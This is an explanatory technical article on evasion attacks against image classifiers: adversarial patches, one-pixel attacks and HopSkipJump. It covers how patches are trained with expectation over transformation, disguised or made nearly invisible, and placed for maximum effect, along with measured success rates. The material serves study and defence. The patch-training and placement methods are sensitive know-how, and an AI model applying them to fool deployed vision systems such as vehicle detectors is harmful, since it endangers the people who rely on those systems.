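# Adversarial patches, pixel attacks and HopSkipJump: how they fool image classifiers, and their limits

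## Evasion attacks and what an attacker can see and change

An evasion attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. For example, the model might label an altered photograph of a cat "dog", though a person would still see a cat. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Evasion happens while the model is in use, unlike poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data, code or weights during training.

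An adversarial patch covers part of the picture with a bold pattern. A pixel attack recolours one pixel or a few. HopSkipJump makes a faint change to the whole image, which it finds by running the model many times and recording its outputs. The access an attacker needs differs considerably between these attacks. It is easy to confuse read access, which is what the attacker can learn from the model, with write access, which is what the attacker can alter in its input.

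### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, its brightness, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales to between 0 and 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so each 32-by-32 image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has 3,072 numbers.

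The network turns these numbers into one raw score per class, called a logit. A final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. If class i has logit z_i, the probability of class i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j. Logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck" become roughly 66, 24 and 10 per cent. The top label is the class with the largest probability, here "cat".

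An attacker who sees only the label gets much less information than one who also sees the probabilities. Suppose a change to the picture lowers the probability of "cat" from 66 to 46 per cent and raises that of "dog" from 24 to 44. An attacker who sees the probabilities can tell that the change helped, but one who sees only the label learns almost nothing, because the label is still "cat". The label switches only at the decision boundary, the set of images at which two classes tie for the highest probability.

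An attacker who has the weights can do much better than trial and error. Training calculates how much the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) would change if each weight changed slightly. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and does the same calculation for the pixels. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, a list with one entry for each number in the image. An entry of 3 means that brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03, and an entry of −3 means that darkening it by 0.01 does. One backward pass through the network gives the attacker the direction in which to change all 3,072 numbers.

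### Where adversarial examples came from

Evasion attacks are older than modern image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates early cases to 1988 and, for the linear classifiers in spam filters, to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would push an image into a chosen wrong class. This is hard to solve directly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the squared size of the change and the loss for the wrong class, and repeated this with different weights until they had the closest image that worked. The changes were hardly visible. Other networks often misclassified the same altered image, including networks with a different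 structure or different training images.

Szegedy's group had no firm explanation, and many people suspected the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the cause was their linearity. A purely linear model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. No input moves by more than ε, but n may be in the hundreds of thousands, so the tiny changes can add up to a large one.

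If real networks behave roughly linearly near a given image, the same trick should work on them in one step. This is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the image, J the loss and ∇ₓJ its gradient with respect to the input. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, the method changed the classification by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, from "panda" to "gibbon". Random noise of the same size has no comparable effect, because its effects on the output cancel out on average. Good accuracy on grainy photographs is therefore poor evidence that a model will withstand an attack. Linearity may not be the full explanation. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible one, that models rely on image features that do not match what people perceive.

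### What the attacker can learn from the model

With white-box access the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute gradients. This is often unrealistic for a commercial system, but defenders want to know how a model fares against the best-informed opponent, and anyone can download an openly released model. With score access the attacker can submit images and read the probability of each class, but can't see the weights. With label-only access the attacker sees only the top class for each query. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a recent attack of this type, assumes no access to the model's structure, weights, gradients, probabilities or training data. Attacks that need only the label are called "decision-based" or "hard-label".

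Many real services return probabilities for only a few of the likeliest classes, which gives an attacker more information than label-only access but less than full score access. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), who point this out in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks, found only one earlier attack designed for this case. They adapted a strong score-based attack to it, allowing 100,000 queries and revealing only the top class's probability. A label-only attack that ignored this probability mostly did better.

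An attacker who cannot query the target can build the attack on a substitute, a different model to which the attacker has white-box access. The attack transfers if it also works on the target. Whether it transfers depends largely on how closely the decision boundaries of the two models agree. Some attackers combine querying with transfer by first querying the target and training the substitute on its replies. The common term "black-box" covers everything from access to a full list of probabilities to no replies, so it does not specify how much the attacker can see.

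An attacker who queries the target model depends on both the content of its replies and the query budget, which is the number of times the attacker may run the model. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that label-only attacks can take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, while Vassilev and colleagues say recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how small the change to the picture must be and whether any wrong class will do. The time that queries take does little to protect a single picture. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) reported in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that Google's image service then accepted 1,800 requests a minute, so 20,000 queries would take about eleven minutes. Fees, fraud detection and the need to attack thousands of pictures are bigger obstacles.

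### What the attacker can alter

What an attacker can change (write access) is separate from what they can see (read access). Someone who uploads a photograph to an online service controls every pixel of the file but may see only a label in return. Someone who has downloaded the exact model behind a shop's camera knows all its weights, but can influence its input only by wearing or carrying something.

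MITRE's *AI Model Access*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, puts what an attacker can see and what they can change on one scale, which runs from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical environment where its data is collected. That is reasonable for a broad catalogue but unhelpful for comparing attacks, since an attacker can have both kinds of access at once. Vassilev and colleagues treat control over test data and the ability to send queries as two distinct capabilities, and knowledge of the model as a further dimension.

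The number of pixels an attack changes is also a poor guide to the write access it needs. Changing exactly one pixel takes precise control of the digital file, because a camera, a resizing step or heavy compression would tend to blend that pixel into its neighbours. A patch changes far more of the image, but an attacker may be able to deliver it by putting a sticker on a table. An attacker working through a camera does not control the lighting, distance or angle, so the pattern has to work as all three vary. Querying is also awkward, because each trial means presenting a physical object again.

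Some, but not all, attackers must also keep the change inconspicuous. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) note in *Adversarial Patch* that many systems run without anyone checking each input, and that a person who notices a strange sticker may take it for art.

### How large a change is

To compare attacks, researchers need a measure of how far the altered image lies from the original. Three are standard:

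- L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. In a colour image Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, whether one or all three of its colour values have changed.
- L2 distance is the straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, however many others change too.

For example, in a grey image of 3 by 3 pixels, all at brightness 0.5, an attacker can add 0.05 to each of the nine pixels or add the same total, 0.45, to the centre pixel alone.

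| Change | Total added | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 on all nine pixels | 0.45 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 on the centre pixel | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.15 on the centre pixel | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A rule that no value may change by more than 0.1 permits the spread-out change and forbids the other two, while a rule that only one pixel may change forbids the spread-out change and permits the other two. Under L2, the spread-out change is the same size as a single-pixel change of 0.15, which is a third of the change to the centre pixel when the whole total is applied there.

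In a linear model, putting a given total change into the most influential pixel works at least as well as spreading it out. But each value must stay between 0 and 1, so a colour pixel, which has three values, can change by a total of 3 at most. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by just 0.007 adds up to about 21, and doing the same to a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels adds up to over 1,000. A one-pixel attacker can make only a much smaller total change and has to find a pixel with unusual influence, which is a reason to expect the attack to work better on small pictures.

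None of these distances perfectly measures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner concede, and they suit patches particularly badly. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers only 5 per cent of a 224-by-224 picture, but it can change all 2,500 of its pixels by the maximum amount, so it is large by all three measures. The natural limit for a patch is the share of the picture it covers. The choice of measure also matters for defence. Brown and colleagues point to models trained to resist small changes that still failed when attackers searched using a different distance measure.

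### What counts as success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong class chosen beforehand. If C(x) is the label of the original image and C(x′) is the label of the altered one, the untargeted goal is C(x′) ≠ C(x) and the targeted goal is C(x′) = t, where t is the chosen class. In both cases, x′ must stay within the permitted distance and the attacker must stay within the query budget.

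The targeted goal is much harder to achieve, especially for an attacker who sees only labels. Yuan and colleagues measured this on 5,000 images from each of three test sets. They moved each image in a direction derived from a picture of an unrelated class and checked whether the model gave the target label at any point, limiting the change only by the range of pixel values. This succeeded in 21 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10, 3.6 per cent on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 0.5 per cent on ImageNet (a thousand). Directions derived from a picture of the target class succeeded more often, in 39, 12 and 10 per cent of cases. The tests did not all use the same model, so the fall cannot be attributed entirely to the number of classes, but directions derived from unrelated classes clearly rarely work when there are many classes.

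Success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are not interchangeable, even when they come from the same runs. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) ran only targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, nine per image, and counted the untargeted attack as successful if any of the nine worked.

Most attacks tailor the change to one image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a universal attack as one that uses a single change that works on all or most images. This change takes more effort to make, but whoever has it can reuse it or pass it on to others, who don't need to know anything about the model.

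### What the patch, pixel and HopSkipJump attacks require

The patch of Brown and colleagues replaces a region of the image or is placed in the scene as a printed sticker. To make it, an attacker needs white-box access to the target model or to substitute models, but doesn't need to know the image it will appear in. The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues changes a single pixel by any amount and requires access to the model's scores, though Brown and colleagues describe it as white-box. HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, can change every value in the image file but keeps the overall change small in L2 or L-infinity distance. It requires only the top label for each query.

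## How an adversarial patch is trained

A patch has to work in photographs the attacker has never seen, so Brown and colleagues trained it much like a network, using many photographs. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and adjusted the patch's colours so that the classifier would give the chosen wrong label as often as possible. The earlier attacks in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) also work across many images, but they alter the whole image, so an attacker cannot deliver them as a sticker.

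### Pasting the patch and scoring the result

Brown and colleagues write the pasting step as A(p, x, l, t), where p is the patch, x the image, l the location and t a transformation, such as a rotation by 10 degrees or a reduction to a third of the size. The operation first applies t to the patch and then puts the result into the image at l. A mask, a grid of ones and zeros, marks the pixels that belong to the patch, so the patch can be any shape. The patch completely replaces the image at those pixels and leaves the rest unchanged.

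The attacker looks for the patch p̂ that satisfies

p̂ = arg max_p E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) is the probability the model assigns to the target class ŷ, say "toaster", when given the patched image. E is the average over images drawn at random from a training set X, transformations from a distribution T and locations from a distribution L. The arg max picks the patch with the highest average log probability. Because of the logarithm, raising the probability from 1 to 2 per cent counts as much as raising it from 50 to 100, so images on which the patch fails badly have a large influence on the result.

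There are too many combinations of image, location and transformation to try them all, so the attacker uses gradient ascent on random samples. At each step, the attacker draws a few new combinations, calculates the gradient of the average log-probability with respect to the patch, and moves the patch slightly in that direction. The backward pass continues from the pasted image through the pasting step to the patch. This works even when the patch is rotated or scaled, because each pasted pixel is a weighted mix of patch pixels, and the weights are known once the program has drawn an angle and a size.

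The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes an open-source patch attack in its *art.attacks.evasion* module. By default, the attack runs for 500 iterations with 16 images in a batch, rotates the patch by up to 22.5 degrees and scales it to between 10 and 100 per cent.

### One training step

A toy linear model with two classes, "toaster" and "banana", has a fixed weight for each position in the image. Brightening a pixel by 0.1 raises the toaster logit, relative to the banana logit, by 0.1 times the weight at that position. The patch is two adjacent grey pixels, both at brightness 0.5, and its target class is "toaster".

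The program draws two combinations. In photo A, it pastes the patch upright in the top left corner, where its left pixel falls on a weight of 4 and its right pixel on a weight of −2. The model gives "toaster" a probability of 20 per cent. In photo B, it pastes the patch upside down in the bottom right corner, where the left pixel falls on a weight of 2 and the right pixel on a weight of 3. The probability of "toaster" is now 40 per cent.

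With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability for a patch pixel is the weight under it times (1 − the probability of "toaster"):

| | Photo A | Photo B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pixel | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Right pixel | 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6 | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.1 |

With a step size of 0.1, the left pixel goes from 0.5 to 0.72 and the right pixel from 0.5 to 0.51. The probability of "toaster" rises from 20 to 37 per cent in photo A and from 40 to 52 per cent in photo B, which changes B's label.

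If the attacker had used photo A alone, the same step would have moved the left pixel to 0.82 and the right pixel to 0.34. That patch works better on photo A, where "toaster" reaches 55 per cent and becomes the label. On photo B it reaches only 44 per cent, and the label remains "banana". Darkening the right pixel makes "toaster" more probable on photo A but less probable on photo B, so averaging over both photos nearly cancels that change. Over hundreds of steps, the changes that remain are those that raise the target's probability in most of the draws.

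### What each average contributes

Averaging over images and locations makes the patch universal. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) first trained patches without this averaging, each for one photograph and one location. The patches measured 42 by 42 pixels, about 2 per cent of the image, and were placed near the corners to avoid covering the main object. About three quarters of them produced the target class with at least 90 per cent confidence, but shifting a patch by a single pixel was enough to restore the original label. Moving a patch to another photograph also failed, unless a wide border of the old photograph was moved with it.

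Karmon and colleagues then trained again, drawing a random photograph from a set of 100 and a random location at each step. This time the patches worked on new photographs. When they pasted patches for 14 target classes into the corner of 100 test images, the target became the top label in 89 per cent of cases. However, the values in these patches could go beyond the range that an image file can store. With valid colours, the figure was 74 per cent. Results also varied a lot by target. The "baseball" patch raised the average probability of its target above 90 per cent on most kinds of photograph, while the "volcano" patch never reached 50 per cent on any. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can more easily imitate a class with a distinctive local texture than one that depends on the overall shape of a scene.

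Averaging over transformations keeps the patch effective when it is rotated or resized. Brown and colleagues took this method, called expectation over transformation, from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working after a slight change of angle, so Athalye and colleagues maximised the target label's average log-probability over a distribution of rotations, shifts, sizes, brightness levels and noise. They sampled new transformations at every gradient step. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs this way and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4 per cent of these tests. They also applied the method to solid objects by rendering them from random viewpoints during training. The classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle coloured this way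 "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs.

The attacker has to choose the training distribution, and there is no reason to expect the patch to work outside it. Brown and colleagues advise readers who print their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. A wider distribution also requires a larger change to the image. Athalye and colleagues found that an image that only has to fool the classifier when rotated by up to 30 degrees needs a smaller change than one that has to fool it under rotation, shifting and rescaling together. A patch can already take any colour, so the main way to make a larger change is to increase its area. This is partly why universal patches are so much larger than changes made for one image at one location.

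The formula above uses a single model, but the attacker can add up the log-probabilities from several models and follow the combined gradient to help the patch transfer to other models. A pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one network then gains little, because the other networks don't respond to it. Karmon and colleagues trained on only one network and describe their patches as specific to it.

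### The original experiments

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They trained some patches on a single model and tested them on the same one. They trained an "ensemble" patch on all five models and averaged its success across them. For a black-box test, they trained a patch on four models and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster.

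For each patch size, Brown and colleagues pasted the patch at random locations into 400 randomly chosen test images. A randomly placed patch sometimes hides the main object, which could by itself change the label. The toaster picture is a useful control because it hides objects just as often, yet it was much less effective than the trained patches. Karmon and colleagues read the published curves as showing that a white-box patch must cover about 10 per cent of the image to work in about 90 per cent of cases.

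The best-known result comes from a single demonstration, in which Brown and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When they put a printed toaster patch on the table and took another photograph, VGG16 labelled the new one "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. They had trained this patch, the ensemble patch, on five models including VGG16. The demonstration shows that the patch still worked after being printed in colour and photographed, but not that it transfers to models it wasn't trained on. The patch had some effect on a phone app that they had not trained it against, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. Later studies measured the effects of patch size, position and printing, as well as transfer between models, much more thoroughly.

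The training procedure has changed little since. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) uses it against the object detectors of self-driving cars. It pastes the patch into images, transforms it at random, runs the model, updates the patch, and repeats with new images.

### Disguised patches

A trained patch looks like a garish, slightly psychedelic sticker. To make one less suspicious, Brown and colleagues propose adding a constraint to the objective:

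‖p − p_orig‖_∞ < ε

Here p_orig is a harmless picture of the attacker's choice, and no colour value in the patch may differ from it by ε or more. A small ε keeps the resemblance close but leaves less room for the attack. The experiment replaced this hard limit with a penalty on the L2 distance to a tie-dye pattern, and used a patch shaped like a peace sign. The disguised patch kept much of its power but had to be larger. Karmon and colleagues read the results as showing that it had to cover about 35 per cent of the image to match a plain patch covering 10 per cent.

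This disguise is aimed at people, who see the sticker but don't suspect its purpose. A patch can also be disguised from the network, meaning that the network doesn't assign the patch alone to the target class. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) tested for this by giving the network each patch on its own. For each method they compared, the experimenters collected 250 universal attacks that were disguised in this sense. Such a patch can push the network towards labelling a photograph "toaster" even though the network doesn't label the patch itself "toaster".

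In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) tried to hide the patch altogether. Their invisible adversarial patch (IAP) is not universal, so the attacker uses white-box access to make a new patch for each photograph, then edits it into the file.

The program first chooses where to put the patch. It uses Grad-CAM, a standard technique that produces a heatmap of the regions that most raise a model's score for a class. It also estimates how easily a person would notice a change at each pixel. Changes are easier to notice in a clear sky than in foliage, so this sensitivity is roughly one divided by the local variation in colour. For every possible window, the program divides each pixel's heat by its sensitivity and adds up the results. It picks the window with the highest total, which favours visually busy areas that are important to the model.

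Training starts from the photograph's own pixels in that window, so the patch is invisible at first. The loss falls as the target class becomes more probable and as the true class becomes less probable, and it rises with the visible change, which weights each pixel's change by that pixel's sensitivity. To preserve hue, the program averages the gradient over red, green and blue and multiplies all three values by the same factor. For example, a pixel at (0.60, 0.30, 0.20) might become (0.66, 0.33, 0.22), which is the same hue but brighter. Most of the invisibility comes from this update rule. When Dutta and Zhang replaced it with Adam, a common optimiser that changes each colour separately, the attack succeeded slightly more often but the patch was much easier to see.

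They tested IAP on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with "toaster" as the target and a patch covering 14 per cent of the picture. It succeeded on 99.1 to 99.6 per cent of them, depending on which of four models they attacked. Patches like those Brown and colleagues made succeeded on 97.9 to 100 per cent at the same size, so hiding the patch barely reduced the success rate. SSIM measures structural similarity, with identical images scoring 1. The region under the IAP patch scored 0.90 to 0.98 against the original, while the region under a conventional patch scored 0.01 or less.

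Dutta and Zhang also showed pairs of clean and attacked photographs to 28 people with a background in machine learning. Participants could pick one picture as attacked, or answer that both looked clean or both looked attacked. They identified the attacked picture 4.2 per cent of the time for IAP, and 94.5 per cent of the time for a simpler attack that limits every colour change within the patch to 16 of 255 levels. A uniform limit on colour changes evidently hides a patch poorly, at least from people who are looking for one.

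IAP needs a fairly large area to spread its changes over. Its success rate against one model fell from 99.4 per cent to 72.2 per cent when the patch covered only 2 per cent of the picture. Training took about 19 seconds per photograph on a data-centre processor. That is little time for an attacker with one file to alter, but a sticker made this way would blend into only one scene.

### Do patches work by being salient?

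Brown and colleagues suggested that patches work by being far more salient to the network than any real object. An ImageNet photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, so a classifier must learn to pick out the most salient item. The toaster control fits this explanation, since a trained patch is more effective than a real toaster of the same size, as if it were an exaggerated version of one. Many of the patches that Karmon and colleagues trained also resemble miniature versions of their targets, with fur, eyes or a rough outline.

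Yet Karmon and colleagues concluded that the explanation was wrong. They used gradients to repair patched images, changing any pixels in the image until the original label returned. In another version, they pushed the image away from the target class. They then found the 42-by-42 window that the repair had changed most. If the network's error were concentrated in the patch, one would expect the repair to be there too. Measured by the largest single change, this window overlapped the patch in less than 1 per cent of cases. Measured by the total change, it overlapped the patch in about 5 per cent of cases for patches with valid colours and almost never for the others. A randomly placed window would overlap a patch in the corner about 3 per cent of the time.

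This result doesn't refute the salience explanation, because a gradient measures how much a further small change to a region would matter, not how much the region already contributes. In a linear model, a pixel contributes its weight times its brightness, but its gradient is just its weight. A pixel with weight 5 and brightness 0.1 contributes only 0.5, compared with 2 for a pixel with weight 2 and brightness 1, but it has the larger gradient, so a repair would start with it.

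Heatmaps have a similar weakness. In *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) pasted patches covering 8 per cent of the image into the corners of 50,000 photographs. With ordinary patches, Grad-CAM placed 76 per cent of its heat for the target class on the patch, much as the salience explanation predicts. They then trained new patches with an added loss term that penalised heat on the patch. These received only 7 per cent of the heat, less than their share of the area, but still produced the target class 78 per cent of the time. The patch was the only change to the photograph, so it must have caused the error, even though the heatmap did not highlight it.

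Some patches don't show up on the heatmap even without such training. Subramanya and colleagues tested ordinary universal patches on a different model and found that the share of the heatmap's heat that fell on the patch ranged from 98 per cent for the target "TV" to zero for "bus". The bus patch still succeeded on 93 per cent of images.

In Dutta and Zhang's own check of IAP, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map lay outside the patch in about 70 per cent of the attacked photographs. The figure was 54 per cent for ResNet-50 and 81 per cent for the larger of two transformer models. They take this as evidence that a patch need not draw the model's attention. The result is certainly a problem for defences that find patches by looking for hot spots. It is weaker evidence about what causes the error, because Subramanya and colleagues had already shown that a successful patch can be missing from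 the map. The patch's position also makes the result harder to interpret, since IAP is designed to put the patch where the map for the true class was already hot.

Measurements inside the network give better evidence. Near its output, a convolutional network has a coarse grid of feature vectors, each encoding what it detected in one area of the image. Many networks average these vectors and classify the average, so a few very long vectors can outweigh the rest. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, found such vectors at the position of the patch. In ResNet-50, with a patch covering 5 per cent of the image, the change in the vectors there was 3.4 times as long as the average vector in a clean image. The ratio was only 1.05 at an early layer and grew with depth.

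Yu and colleagues made these patches with the LaVAN method, so the same kind of patch dominates the network's features yet barely shows up in a gradient test. When they added a step that shortens unusually long vectors, the networks classified more patched images correctly, so the long vectors are probably part of the cause of the errors. Brown and colleagues were largely right that universal patches are salient in networks of this type, if "salient" means producing very strong features, but gradients and heatmaps don't reliably point to the patch.

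Patches made for a single image may work differently. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) studied changes spread over the whole image. It found that universal changes, designed to work on many images, contain features of their own, and the photograph acts like noise added to them. Changes made for one image had no such features and worked only in combination with that image. If the same holds for patches, it would explain why an IAP patch can fool a classifier without standing out, but IAP's experiments did not test this.

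Brown and colleagues also predicted that an object detector, which labels every object in the scene instead of choosing one, would report a toaster where the patch is and handle the rest of the picture normally. This does not hold for every detector. In *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues attacked DETR, a detector built on attention. In attention, each part of the network's input draws information from the other parts in proportion to calculated weights. Their patch drew the attention of all parts to a single position, and the detector then missed the remaining objects. They had optimised the patch to do this, so an ordinary toaster patch might well be less disruptive.

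*STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes the same mechanism in vision transformers (classifiers built on attention), where the patch increases the attention weights on its own position and so steers the final label. Some direct evidence comes from other kinds of model. In a robot controller that *DRIFT* (2026) attacked, 28 to 33 per cent of the attention from the word "bowl" to one camera image went to the patch, which covered 3.5 per cent of that image. But attention weights may be only part of the mechanism. *TAPDreamer* (2026), an attack on a model that predicts the results of a robot's actions, traced the patch's effect to coordinated changes in the attention weights and the information they carry, not just to greater attention to the patch.

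## When a patch works: size, position, model and camera

How often a patch works depends on its size, its position in the picture, the model classifying the picture, and how printing and photographing the patch change its pattern. Researchers have measured each of these factors, but mostly in separate experiments that define success differently, so their percentages often can't be compared.

### Size and position

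Brown and colleagues pasted their patches at random positions, so their success rates average over good and bad positions. Kimhi, Kimhi and Mendelson (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured success at each position separately. Their dataset, PatchMap, covers 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two ready-made patches and three patch sizes. They centred each patch on every second pixel, across and down, which gives 12,544 positions (112 × 112) per photograph and about 150 million placements overall. For each placement they recorded ResNet-50's label and confidence. They included only photographs that the model classified correctly without a patch, and counted any wrong label as a success.

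One patch was originally trained to produce "plate" and the other "electric guitar". Kimhi and colleagues chose them because they did best out of ten in a trial on 50 images, so a typical patch would probably do somewhat worse. The results for the plate patch were:

| Side of patch (pixels) | Share of image | Success at the best position | Fall in confidence at the worst position for the model | Success at a random position |
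|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0% | 84% | 0.62 | 39% |
| 25 | 1.2% | 79% | 0.60 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 69% | 0.45 | not given |

The fall in confidence is how much the probability of the correct class drops, on a scale from 0 to 1. The guitar patch was more effective than the plate patch when each was in its best positions, with 94 per cent success at full size and a fall of 0.71, but the plate patch remained more effective in poor positions.

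Shrinking the patch from 50 to 25 pixels a side halves its success at random positions but barely changes its success at the best position. A small patch can still often fool the classifier, but only in the right place, and finding it may take thousands of queries or a copy of the model. The attacker also gets 12,544 attempts per photograph in the best-position figures. Some photographs lie so close to a decision boundary that a plain grey square over the right detail might also change the label, but Kimhi and colleagues give no figures for such a square.

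An attacker can guess a good position from the picture alone, without querying the target model or computing gradients. Kimhi and colleagues used a segmentation network, which estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to an object rather than the background. Their program slides a window the size of the patch over the picture, adds up the probabilities inside it, and pastes the patch where the total is highest.

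They report that this raised success by 8 percentage points over random placement and by 13 over fixed placement, which was the best of four preset offsets from the centre. Their detailed results support the second figure better than the first. With the large plate patch on four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the average gain was 13 points over fixed placement but only 6 over random placement. Across all the patches and sizes they tabulate, the average gain over random placement ranged from 2.4 to 5.8 points. Fixed placement is a weak baseline because it usually did worse than random.

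On ResNet-50, choosing the position this way raised the success of the large plate patch from 39 to 46 per cent, still far below the 84 per cent at the best position. One reason is that the segmentation marks the whole object, while a classifier may rely on a distinctive part of it, such as a dog's head. The rule helped small patches too. A 10-pixel patch fooled ResNet-18 on 27 per cent of photographs, compared with 18 per cent at random positions. (The paper puts the area of this patch at 2 per cent of the image, but 100 pixels out of 50,176 is 0.2 per cent.)

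PatchMap counts any wrong label as a success, so its patches are not directly comparable with those of Brown and colleagues, which had to produce one particular wrong label. Brown and colleagues' patches had to cover about 10 per cent of the image to work reliably, which makes PatchMap's look far more efficient.

### The model

The PatchMap patches come from *ImageNet-Patch*, in which Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) set out to build a quick test of how well models withstand patches. Training a new patch for every model is slow, so they trained ten patches once and tried them on 127 models. They trained each patch on three older networks together (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet), randomly shifting it and rotating it by up to 22.5 degrees. They then pasted each patch, which measured 50 by 50 pixels (5 per cent of the image), into 5,000 test photographs.

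| Model | Used to train the patches | Correct without patch | Correct with patch | Target label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | yes | 58% | 9% | 61% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 70% | 29% | 43% |
| AlexNet | yes | 56% | 11% | 26% |
| Inception-v3 | no | 70% | 41% | 11% |
| GoogLeNet | no | 70% | 47% | 9% |
| MobileNet | no | 74% | 54% | 2% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | no | 64% | 49% | 0.3% |

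The patches fairly often disrupted models they had not been trained on, but seldom produced the chosen label. On GoogLeNet, the target was the top label for 9 per cent of photographs. It was among the top five for 33 per cent, because the patch had raised its score. As a control, Pintor and colleagues pasted in random patches, which were less harmful than the trained ones.

The last row shows one of three models that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. All three gave the target label less than 1 per cent of the time but lost 13 to 16 percentage points of accuracy. A test that counted only targeted successes would have made them look almost immune. Among the models trained on many more ordinary images, two lost only 6 and 9 points, but a third lost 23.

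The models in the table are convolutional networks, which build up their analysis from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of squares and uses attention to relate each square to all the others. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested four of these on a simple task, deciding whether a picture shows a person. They adapted a patch method designed for convolutional networks, including simulated creases like those in clothing, and trained a separate patch for each model. The share of people that the model missed with the patch in place varied enormously:

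| Pre-trained model | People missed with patch |
|---|---|
| Google ViT, ImageNet-21k version | 40.04% |
| DINOv3 | 65.17% |
| Google ViT, standard version | 66.40% |
| DINO | 99.97% |

All four models share the same basic design, ViT-B/16, so the choice between transformers and convolutional networks can't explain the spread. Their most obvious difference is pre-training, the general training on a large image collection that each model received before Cools and colleagues adapted it to this task. The two DINO models, for example, were pre-trained on images without labels.

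Pre-training is therefore a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Cools and colleagues trained one patch per model, with a single random seed and between 3,024 and 5,328 training steps, so some of the spread may arise because training produced more effective patches for some models than for others. They suggest that a larger pre-training dataset makes a model more resistant, but one model of each kind is weak evidence for that. The mixed results of Pintor and colleagues also cast doubt on it.

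The experiment also does not show whether transformers are more or less vulnerable than convolutional networks, because Cools and colleagues did not attack a convolutional network. Their patches covered 30 to 60 per cent of the image, at random positions. A blank square of that size would often hide the person, and they leave a comparison with harmless patches to future work. Dutta and Zhang provide better evidence on architecture. Their much smaller, invisible patches almost always worked on both ResNet-50 and two transformers, so an attacker with white-box access can evidently defeat either design.

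### What printing and photography do to the pattern

When an attacker pastes a patch into an image file, the model receives exactly the colours that training produced. The printer, the scene's lighting, the lens, the sensor and the camera's software all alter a printed patch before it reaches the model.

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The colours lost about 46 per cent of their chroma (roughly, their vividness) on average. The median colour error was 14.4 on a standard scale where a difference above 10 is easy to see.

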